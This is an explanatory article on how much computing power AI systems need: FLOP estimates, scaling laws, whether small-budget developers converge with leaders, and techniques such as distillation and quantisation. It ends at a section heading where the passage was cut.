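# How much computing power AI systems need, and when smaller or slower development is enough

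## How computing power is counted, and what "smaller" and "slower" mean

Computing power, or *compute*, is the arithmetic needed to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The largest language models take hundreds of times more compute than models that run on a laptop, and tens of millions of times more than the 2017 research system they developed from. Compute requires money, electricity and scarce chips, and using more of it has generally produced more capable systems. Developers, researchers and governments therefore disagree about how much compute a given purpose needs, and about what anyone would gain or lose if developers used less or moved more slowly.

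### From parameters to FLOP

A language model handles text in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine which token the model produces next. The unit of computing work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training compute* is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model, and *inference compute* is the FLOP used each time the finished model answers or acts.

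As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token (a forward pass). *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives this layer by layer. A layer of width d has four attention matrices of d × d numbers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and two feed-forward matrices of d × f numbers, where f is the width of the feed-forward part. That makes 4d² + 2df parameters, and twice as many FLOP per token.

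Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the model's error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, for a reason that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives in an appendix. The computer has to find two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass did. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six:

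- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Both rules hold for *dense* models, which use every parameter for every token. Strictly, the parameter count leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because looking up a row takes no arithmetic. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) specifies this exclusion.

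Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), has 8 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3 8B*. Training therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the model takes about 16 billion FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 8 × 10^12 FLOP. Because training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, total inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed about three times as many tokens as it trained on, which is 45 trillion for Llama 3 8B.

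In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested this simple formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Most of what the formula omits is the part of attention that takes more computation as the text gets longer. For training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula.

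Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. That share, the *utilisation*, is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The two methods normally agree within a factor of two, but they agree less well for Llama 3 8B. Meta reports 1.3 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100, whose peak is close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed those hours would yield about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the formula's estimate of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP implies a utilisation of only 15%. Idle chips, or hours that Meta counted outside the final run, would explain the gap. Such gaps are a good reason not to read any of these figures to more than one digit.

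Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning after the main training. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the developer adjusts it towards the answers that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the computation in this stage with the same two rules. Writing the answers takes one forward pass, evaluating them with a reference model takes another, and adjusting the model takes as much computation as ordinary training. The total is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter for every token the model writes.

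### The largest training runs

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most widely used public database of these estimates, puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, roughly 700 times the figure for Llama 3 8B. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened in September 2025, already listed Grok 4 as the largest, and Epoch AI's overview of its findings still did a year later. The table lists some of Epoch AI's estimates alongside the worked example. Its first row comes from a calculation in *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods.

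| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer (2017) | 7 × 10^18 | 1/100,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 53 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 640 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 700 |

These numbers vary in reliability. Meta published the size and training data of its models, so the estimates for them are firm. The figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Where a company discloses nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI labels its records as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and the difference between Grok-3 and Grok 4 is smaller than even a factor of 3.

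The largest known training run may not be the largest run, because companies often keep the amount of computing power they use secret. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and, by extrapolating the trend, projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. A record that stands for a year despite that trend could mean that companies have stopped disclosing how much they use, or that they are using their chips for other things. The account of slower growth below gives some evidence for the second explanation.

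### Active and total parameters

Many current models are *mixture-of-experts* models rather than dense ones. They divide much of their network into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The model computes only with the parameters that a token passes through, called the *active* parameters, so both rules of thumb apply to the active count. The *total* count still determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may go through any of the experts and all of them must stay loaded.

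Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, has 47 billion parameters in total and about 12.9 billion active. It takes about 26 billion FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same total size would take 94 billion. However, all 47 billion parameters must fit in memory. At four bits per parameter, a heavily compressed format, they take up 23.5 gigabytes, just within the 24 gigabytes of the workstation card that *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example. The paper sets the limit for a small model at 20 billion active parameters, because active parameters determine the power and time that each query takes. The limit is sensible for that purpose, but under it GPT-OSS-120B counts as small, although that model has 120 billion parameters in total and needs far more memory than most people's computers have.

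Arithmetic is also an incomplete measure of the resources needed to run a model. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, and large models must pass data between many chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index that rates chips for inference by memory and communication as well as FLOP per second. On that index, capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP counts are still the best common measure for comparing models, though they are a poorer guide to how long a user will wait.

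### What "smaller" can mean

People who call for smaller AI systems may want fewer parameters, less training compute or a narrower purpose, and a system can be small in one of these ways and large in another.

A model with fewer active parameters takes less computing power to run, and one with fewer total parameters fits on cheaper machines. Neither count determines how much computing power training takes, because a developer can train a small model on a great deal of text. Llama 3 8B is small by either count, but its training took about seven times the 10^23 FLOP above which Epoch AI classes a model as "large-scale". A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would have taken 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a third less than Llama 3 8B.

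Less training compute makes a model cheaper to produce but often less capable. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate performance to compute, describe how much less. The relation holds best between models built by similar methods. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI did this by putting more work into the stages after the main training, where methods had improved. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also weakens the relation. Erben and colleagues add that some recent models owe part of their ability to computation done while answering, which a count of training FLOP does not include.

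A system's purpose doesn't determine how much compute it uses, but systems with narrower purposes tend to use less. Epoch AI looked for publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP in audio generation, biology and game-playing and found none. It also identified no image generator at that scale. Video is the exception. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 both likely exceeded 10^25 FLOP, though each does little besides make videos.

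### What "slower" can mean

"Slower" is just as ambiguous. It may refer to the time a model takes to answer, the pace at which training runs grow from year to year, or the time a developer spends on checks before release.

Time per answer depends heavily on *reasoning effort*, the amount of text that a model may produce while it works towards an answer. Suppose a user asks a question of 50 tokens. A dense model with 405 billion parameters that answers at once in 200 tokens processes 250 tokens at 810 billion FLOP each, or about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering uses 16 billion FLOP per token, or about 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP in total, over 50% more than the model fifty times its size. If the user also attaches a document of 10,000 tokens, the large model needs more compute than the small one, about 8 × 10^15 FLOP compared with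 5 × 10^14. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't determine which model needs less compute for a given job. A longer wait doesn't always mean more compute either, since the same model on a slower chip does the same arithmetic over a longer time.

Slower growth in training scale refers to a trend across the whole industry over years. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose ones of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. At that rate, training compute would take about four years to grow from the amount used for Llama 3 8B to the amount used for Grok 4. If it only doubled each year, the same growth would take more than nine years.

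Growth in the size of training runs can slow for commercial reasons, without any decision to be careful. The machines for bigger runs exist. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the largest site's capacity at over 20 such runs a month, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about five weeks. But the same chips also have to serve customers and run experiments. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. He says that tying up that share of its chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". A company in that position trains smaller models than it could, but may still release them as fast as it can.

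Longer review before release is another separate choice. *Review time* is the interval between having a working model and releasing it, which a developer can use for testing and correction. A longer review doesn't add to the training run's FLOP, though the tests use some inference compute. Review time also doesn't depend on model size, since a company could hold back a very large model for six months or release a tiny one the day its training ends.

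These quantities can change independently, so a general call for smaller or slower AI leaves most practical questions unanswered. Someone with a job to do needs to know how much computing power it takes, and at what point a modest system is no longer good enough. A developer worried about safety needs to know what capability or speed it can give up for guardrails, oversight and review time, and what it would lose by doing so. A government needs to know which laws, funding rules and terms of access to chips would change what developers choose.

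## When extra computing power stops paying, and when it does not

More training compute makes a language model better at predicting text, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. For some purposes, the gains soon become too small to matter. For others, a developer that can afford more compute keeps its advantage as long as it keeps paying for the extra compute. Which case applies depends largely on how the user measures performance.

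### What a scaling law predicts

A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. For each token in a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a scaling law that predicts loss from training compute C, in FLOP:

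L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The constant 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect predictor can't always identify which of several sensible words a writer chose. The rest is the *reducible loss*, and a tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about 30%. Increasing compute a thousandfold, from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, cuts the reducible loss from 0.29 to 0.10, which lowers the total by about a tenth, from about 1.99 to about 1.80. The first tenfold increase removes 0.087 and the third only 0.043. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 13.7% to 16.5%, and the formula's limit is 18.3%.

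The exponent 0.155 comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models. They fitted loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, grows with N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best split, the last two terms both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.339 and β at 0.285, which gives 0.155.

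Those estimates contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper, refitted the curve and got different values. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, imply that loss approaches a floor of 1.82, with the gap above the floor proportional to compute to the power −0.178. With these values, increasing compute from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP lowers loss from about 2.03 to 1.88.

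Either version extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest Chinchilla-study models had a little over 16 billion parameters and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens, so no run can have used much more than 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2,000 times less than 10^26. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and extended the fitted curves to 300 times the largest run in each set. Curves that matched the known results equally well gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Diminishing returns are well established, but these predictions are not reliable to the second decimal place.

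### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use the scaling law to argue that developers with small, fixed budgets will come close to the performance of the largest ones. They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One never spends more than that on a model, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year.

The fixed-budget developer still improves because hardware and algorithms do. Each year, hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms let each FLOP achieve 2.8 times as much, an estimate examined below in the discussion of smaller models. Together, these trends increase the developer's *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) about 3.9-fold a year. The leader benefits from both trends and also has a growing budget, so its effective compute grows 14-fold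 a year. Putting these rates into the scaling law gives the following results.

| Years since equal budgets | Leader's compute as a multiple of the other's | Fixed-budget loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The leader removes about 34% of its remaining reducible loss each year and the fixed-budget developer about 19%. At first the leader's larger percentage opens a gap. After some time it has so little left to remove that the other developer's 19% is the larger amount, and the gap begins to close. With g for each yearly growth factor, the turning point comes after

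ln[ln(g_hardware × g_algorithms × g_investment) / ln(g_hardware × g_algorithms)] / (0.155 × ln g_investment)

years, which works out at about 3.3. The size of the starting budget drops out of the formula.

The leader's spending can't keep growing at this rate for ever. A single run would cost about $340 million in the tenth year and more than $100 trillion in the twentieth, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. An end to that growth would help the fixed-budget developer, but when Gundlach and colleagues let the leader's growth slow or stop after five years, the gap changed little, because the leader was already gaining little from its extra compute.

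Several of the inputs are old. The hardware rate relies on price trends published in 2022 or earlier. The investment rate is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 divided by the hardware rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson co-wrote, uses 1.36 for hardware and 3.0 for investment and keeps 2.8 for algorithms, which moves the peak only to about 3.5 years. The exponent matters more. The corrected Chinchilla fit brings the peak forward to about 2.9 years, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at about ten years using an older exponent from 2020.

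It is hard to say what a gap of 0.20 or 0.09 means to a user. One way Gundlach and colleagues interpret it is by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts the text better. The number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the gap, which is about 13 at the peak gap of 0.20 and about 30 after ten years, when the gap is 0.09. An ideal observer would therefore still tell the two models apart within a sentence or two, though a human reader would need far more text.

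The second version of the argument concerns people who run models that others have trained. If the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, a user with a fixed budget can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model nine times larger corresponds to 81 times the training compute. The best model the user can afford then improves faster than the leader's models, until the user can afford the best model available. This version depends on someone else continuing to train good models and sell access to them cheaply.

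The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. That gap narrowed quickly, as their second version predicts. Because training budgets were undisclosed, they tested the training argument using parameter counts, which are a poor guide to training compute, as the example of Llama 3 8B showed. The results were inconclusive, and the gap by size looked constant or even growing.

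### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Loss cannot fall below a minimum, so any two developers who both keep improving must end up with similar losses. Fogelson and colleagues found that the same is often not true of other measures of performance.

They illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the AI's work at regular intervals, such as after each portion that would take a person a few hours, and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. The second wants to give the AI the longest task it can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Suppose each step of a task has the same small, independent chance of failing, and one failure ruins the task.

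| Error rate per step | First engineer: success on a 10-step task | Second engineer: longest task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

Both columns result from the same improvement in the model. The first engineer gains almost nine percentage points from the first tenfold cut in errors and less than one from the second, and soon has no reason to pay for the larger model. For the second engineer, each tenfold cut makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, because that length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly, since errors tend to cluster and an AI system may notice and repair its own mistakes, but the two columns would still show different patterns.

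Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure P that changes smoothly with effective compute C and never falls as C grows. They call P "meek" if the gap in P between a faster-growing and a slower-growing developer shrinks to zero whatever their growth rates, and "mighty" if it doesn't. A measure with an upper limit is always meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P divided by log log C tends to zero. The rule for unbounded measures also requires that the rate at which P changes with log log C eventually only rises or only falls, which excludes curves that keep oscillating.

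The double logarithm marks the boundary between a lead that grows and one that shrinks. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and another's 3.9-fold. The logarithms of both amounts grow linearly, and their ratio settles at about 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference of ln 1.93, or about 0.66. The leader would therefore keep a fixed lead on a measure that grew like log log C, and a growing lead on any measure that grew faster. Very few useful measures grow more slowly. Between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, log log C rises by only 0.12, from 3.97 to 4.09.

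In practice, whether more computing power keeps helping usually depends on whether the measure of performance has a ceiling, and people can often choose either kind of measure for the same skill. In chess, the share of games won can't exceed 100%, but a rating of playing strength need not have an upper limit. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power stopped mattering long ago for anyone who only wants to beat humans. Yet engines may go on improving against one another as compute grows by many more orders of magnitude.

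Returns from the compute a model uses while answering follow a similar pattern. If a model makes many attempts at each problem and a checker picks out a correct one, the share of problems solved rises with the number of attempts, then flattens below 100%. A measure can also flatten even if its definition sets no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues cite board-game experiments in which a program's rating stopped rising as it received more compute per move.

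### What fewer errors cost

The error rate also cannot fall below zero. But someone who cares how many times rarer errors become is using a measure with no upper limit, often called the number of nines because 99.9% accuracy has one more nine than 99%. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

Suppose an answer has T tokens and every one must be right. If the unpredictable part of the loss is negligible, a model with reducible loss L gets each token right with probability e^(−L), and the whole answer with probability e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong answer is about L × T, so halving it means halving L. Since L falls with compute C as C^(−0.155), this takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 87, times as much compute.

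This is a rough estimate. It assumes that tokens are independent, although an early mistake can ruin everything after it and some changes of wording may do no harm. It also assumes that loss on the task falls at the same rate as loss on general text, and it uses the uncorrected Chinchilla exponent. With the exponent derived from Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, the factor is about 49. Both figures refer to effective compute, so better algorithms can supply part of the increase.

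Even with the lower figure, making a system much more reliable takes far more compute. Cutting errors tenfold, which adds a nine to reliability, would take about 400,000 times the effective compute with the corrected exponent and 2.8 million times with the original one. By this estimate, the 700-fold difference in training compute between Llama 3 8B and Grok 4 would by itself cut errors by a factor of only about three. At the growth rates in the "Meek Models" argument, the leader would halve its errors about every 1.7 years and the fixed-budget developer about every 3.3 years.

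Whether such a difference is worth the extra computing power depends on what happens after an error. If a person reads every answer and can easily spot the bad ones, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves a little time. If a company runs a million tasks a day unattended, the same cut prevents 10,000 failures a day. Small differences in accuracy also grow over long jobs. Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on MMLU, an older and easier version of the same knowledge test, and found that the leader's advantage lasted longer when a task needed five correct answers than when it needed one.

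Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety. The share of test cases in which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100%, but expected harm is that share multiplied by the damage per incident, which can grow as more capable models take on more consequential work. If misbehaviour halved every 1.7 years, expected harm would still rise as long as the damage per incident grew by more than about 50% a year. No one has shown that misbehaviour falls with compute at that rate, so the example shows only that a falling failure rate doesn't prove risk is falling.

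### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The scaling laws above describe models that learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning or for synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves. Both methods can teach a model things that human text does not contain, so the limit of 1.7 may no longer apply. A tiny difference in average loss can also mean a large difference in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the tokens that depend on them, but ordinary text contains so few of these tokens that learning the rules barely lowers the average loss.

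There is more evidence on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how a model's success rate on held-out problems grows with this kind of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling on that rate. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve climbs. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the curve closely predicted the second half.

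For one model and one training method, extra reinforcement learning eventually stops improving performance. But changing the method or the model can raise that ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 with little extra compute, and a small developer could do the same. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, though that is harder for a small developer to copy.

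Small chess-playing models give another reason to expect large budgets to keep an advantage here. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports on models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters that trained first on human games and then on puzzles, using reinforcement learning. Models with more initial training ended up stronger and also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The paper describes the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. A leader who has already spent more on initial training would therefore gain more from every further FLOP. The most efficient share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning also grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. But most of these runs ended before gains levelled off, and success on a fixed set of puzzles can't exceed 100%, so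 they can't show how long the advantage would last.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model could already do. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better on its first attempt but solved fewer problems in total than the original. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The "Meek Models" argument remains fairly strong if reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more dependable, but the BoxNet result suggests that it sometimes does more. Cheng and colleagues also found that fitted curves predicted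 later results better for some training data and subjects than for others, so the curves should not be extended very far.

The evidence is even weaker for synthetic data. Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Fogelson and colleagues measure how its benefits grow with compute, and no one has tested whether the argument for convergence extends to it.

### Competition

A ceiling on performance doesn't help much when the reward goes to whoever is best. If a government gives a contract to the top-scoring system, a lead of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to win it. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory, which treats each developer's performance separately. They point out that the leader could collect the whole reward every time even as the gap in performance shrinks towards zero. Small differences can also decide a contest between opponents, because each side looks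 for situations that the other handles badly.

Public rankings show that the gap between the top AI models and their competitors has narrowed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed LM Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

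The result is compatible with the prediction that gaps persist on measures with no built-in ceiling, such as these ratings, because the developers in tenth or fiftieth place were not on fixed budgets, and many of them increased their spending too. Voters may also be unable to see differences between two good answers to an everyday question, which would compress the ratings at the top. The finding is good evidence that a customer has more near-equivalent models to choose from than in 2024, but weak evidence about a developer who never spends more than $1,000.

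The same study suggests that being near the top still matters commercially. Among the models that Raman and colleagues could match to traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, those within 150 rating points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens. But usage also spread across more developers as the ratings converged.

### Convergence that comes too late

Mathematical convergence can take many years. In the "Meek Models" calculation, the gap is still about 44% of its peak after ten years, and it takes about seventeen and a half years to fall to a tenth of the peak.

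Fogelson and colleagues give an example based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. They assume that this length doubles every seven months for the leader, and that a fixed-budget developer who was level with the leader at GPT-4's release in March 2023 follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Under these assumptions, the leader's success rate on tasks that take a person four hours is ahead by as much as 47 percentage points at the start of 2028, and the gap drops below five points only in 2034. Over those six years, the longest task the leader's systems can complete grows from 13 times the length of the other developer's to about 360 times. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised estimates and do not offer them as forecasts. Still, a gap that closes in 2034 would be of little help to a business that needs four-hour tasks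 done in 2028.

The delay also depends on whether the leader's methods spread. Both papers assume that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms. But companies keep some methods secret, and Fogelson and colleagues cite research suggesting that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If the fixed-budget developer in the "Meek Models" formula gets only a 1.4-fold gain from algorithms each year while the leader keeps the full 2.8-fold gain, the peak gap doubles to about 0.40. After ten years the gap is still 0.29, larger than the original peak.

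## How smaller models catch up with larger ones

Small models have improved quickly, partly because their developers can reuse what others have worked out. By Epoch AI's figures, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 31% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In May 2025 DeepSeek released a model with 8 billion parameters that correctly answered 61%. Developers usually combine several methods to get such results. Some methods reduce the total compute a job needs, while others only shift compute between training the model and running it.

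### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In one version, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These contain more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token the writer chose. In another version, the teacher writes answers, often with its reasoning, and the student trains on them. This requires only the teacher's text, so a developer can distil from a model it can't download.

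The savings can be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. In January 2025 DeepSeek applied the method to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, training them on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Part of that gain requires extra inference compute, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and its students learned to do the same.

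A student model also tends to reproduce its teacher's mistakes, and it rarely gains abilities the teacher lacks. If no one has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 10^25 FLOP available has no better model to distil from. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself extend the range of what AI can do.

### Training on more text

The Chinchilla rule divides training compute between parameters and text to reach the lowest loss, which means roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. This takes more training compute than a larger model would need to reach the same loss, but the smaller model takes less compute to run. The table compares Llama 3 8B with two hypothetical models that follow the Chinchilla rule, using the corrected curve from Besiroglu and colleagues.

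| | Llama 3 8B | Chinchilla model with the same loss | Chinchilla model with the same training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 33 billion | 77 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 0.66 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Predicted loss | 2.02 | 2.02 | 1.97 |
| FLOP per token when running | 16 billion | 66 billion | 155 billion |

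The small model takes about 5.6 times as much compute to train as the 33-billion-parameter model that predicts text equally well, but only a quarter as much to run. The compute saved in running it offsets the extra training compute after about 12 trillion tokens, a total that a popular product can reach but a specialist one may not.

The curve also implies that a model with 8 billion parameters would only get down to a loss of 1.99 even with unlimited text, so it could never match the 77-billion-parameter model. These figures extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the curve. Good text is also in limited supply.

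Real models show that the method can work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o with about a sixth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the Llama model's. But Alibaba and Meta also used different data and methods, so we can't attribute the result to the amount of text alone.

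### Fewer bits and fewer active parameters

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Anyone who has the parameters can round them to eight or four bits after training, which is called *quantisation*. Rounding to four bits shrinks a model with 32 billion parameters from 64 gigabytes to 16, small enough to fit on a high-end gaming card. The rounded model can also produce text faster because the chip has less data to fetch for every token, though the number of operations stays the same.

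Quantisation fails when the rounding errors add up, and the damage usually grows quickly below four bits. A user who compresses a model therefore can't assume its published test scores still apply. Reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues showed that precision matters during training too.

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by using only part of the network for each token. Two models that Alibaba released together in April 2025 give a rough idea of how much performance this sacrifices. Qwen3-32B is dense, while Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. In Epoch AI's data, the dense model scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond and 79.8% on MMLU-Pro. The mixture-of-experts model scored 62% and 78% with about a tenth of the FLOP per token. The comparison isn't controlled, since Alibaba may have finished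 the two models differently, but a loss of two to five points is small for a tenfold saving. The mixture-of-experts model still needs almost as much memory as the dense one, so it doesn't help someone whose computer can't hold either.

### Retrieval and tools

With *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model doesn't have to store every fact in its parameters. Similarly, tools such as a calculator or a program that runs code take over steps that a small model would often get wrong.

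A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP to process 10,000 tokens of retrieved text. A model with 405 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to answer a short question without retrieval, so the small model saves little arithmetic in this case. It still needs far less memory, and the user can check its answer against the retrieved passages.

Retrieval helps little if the search finds the wrong passage, or if the answer depends on a long argument that no document contains. The model also has to decide what to look up and notice when a result is irrelevant, and small models may lack these skills. Saad-Falcon and colleagues extended their comparison of small and large models to two multi-turn tests, GAIA and Terminal-Bench, and found the same broad pattern as for single questions. This result is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of a small model's success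 comes from its tools.

### More compute per answer

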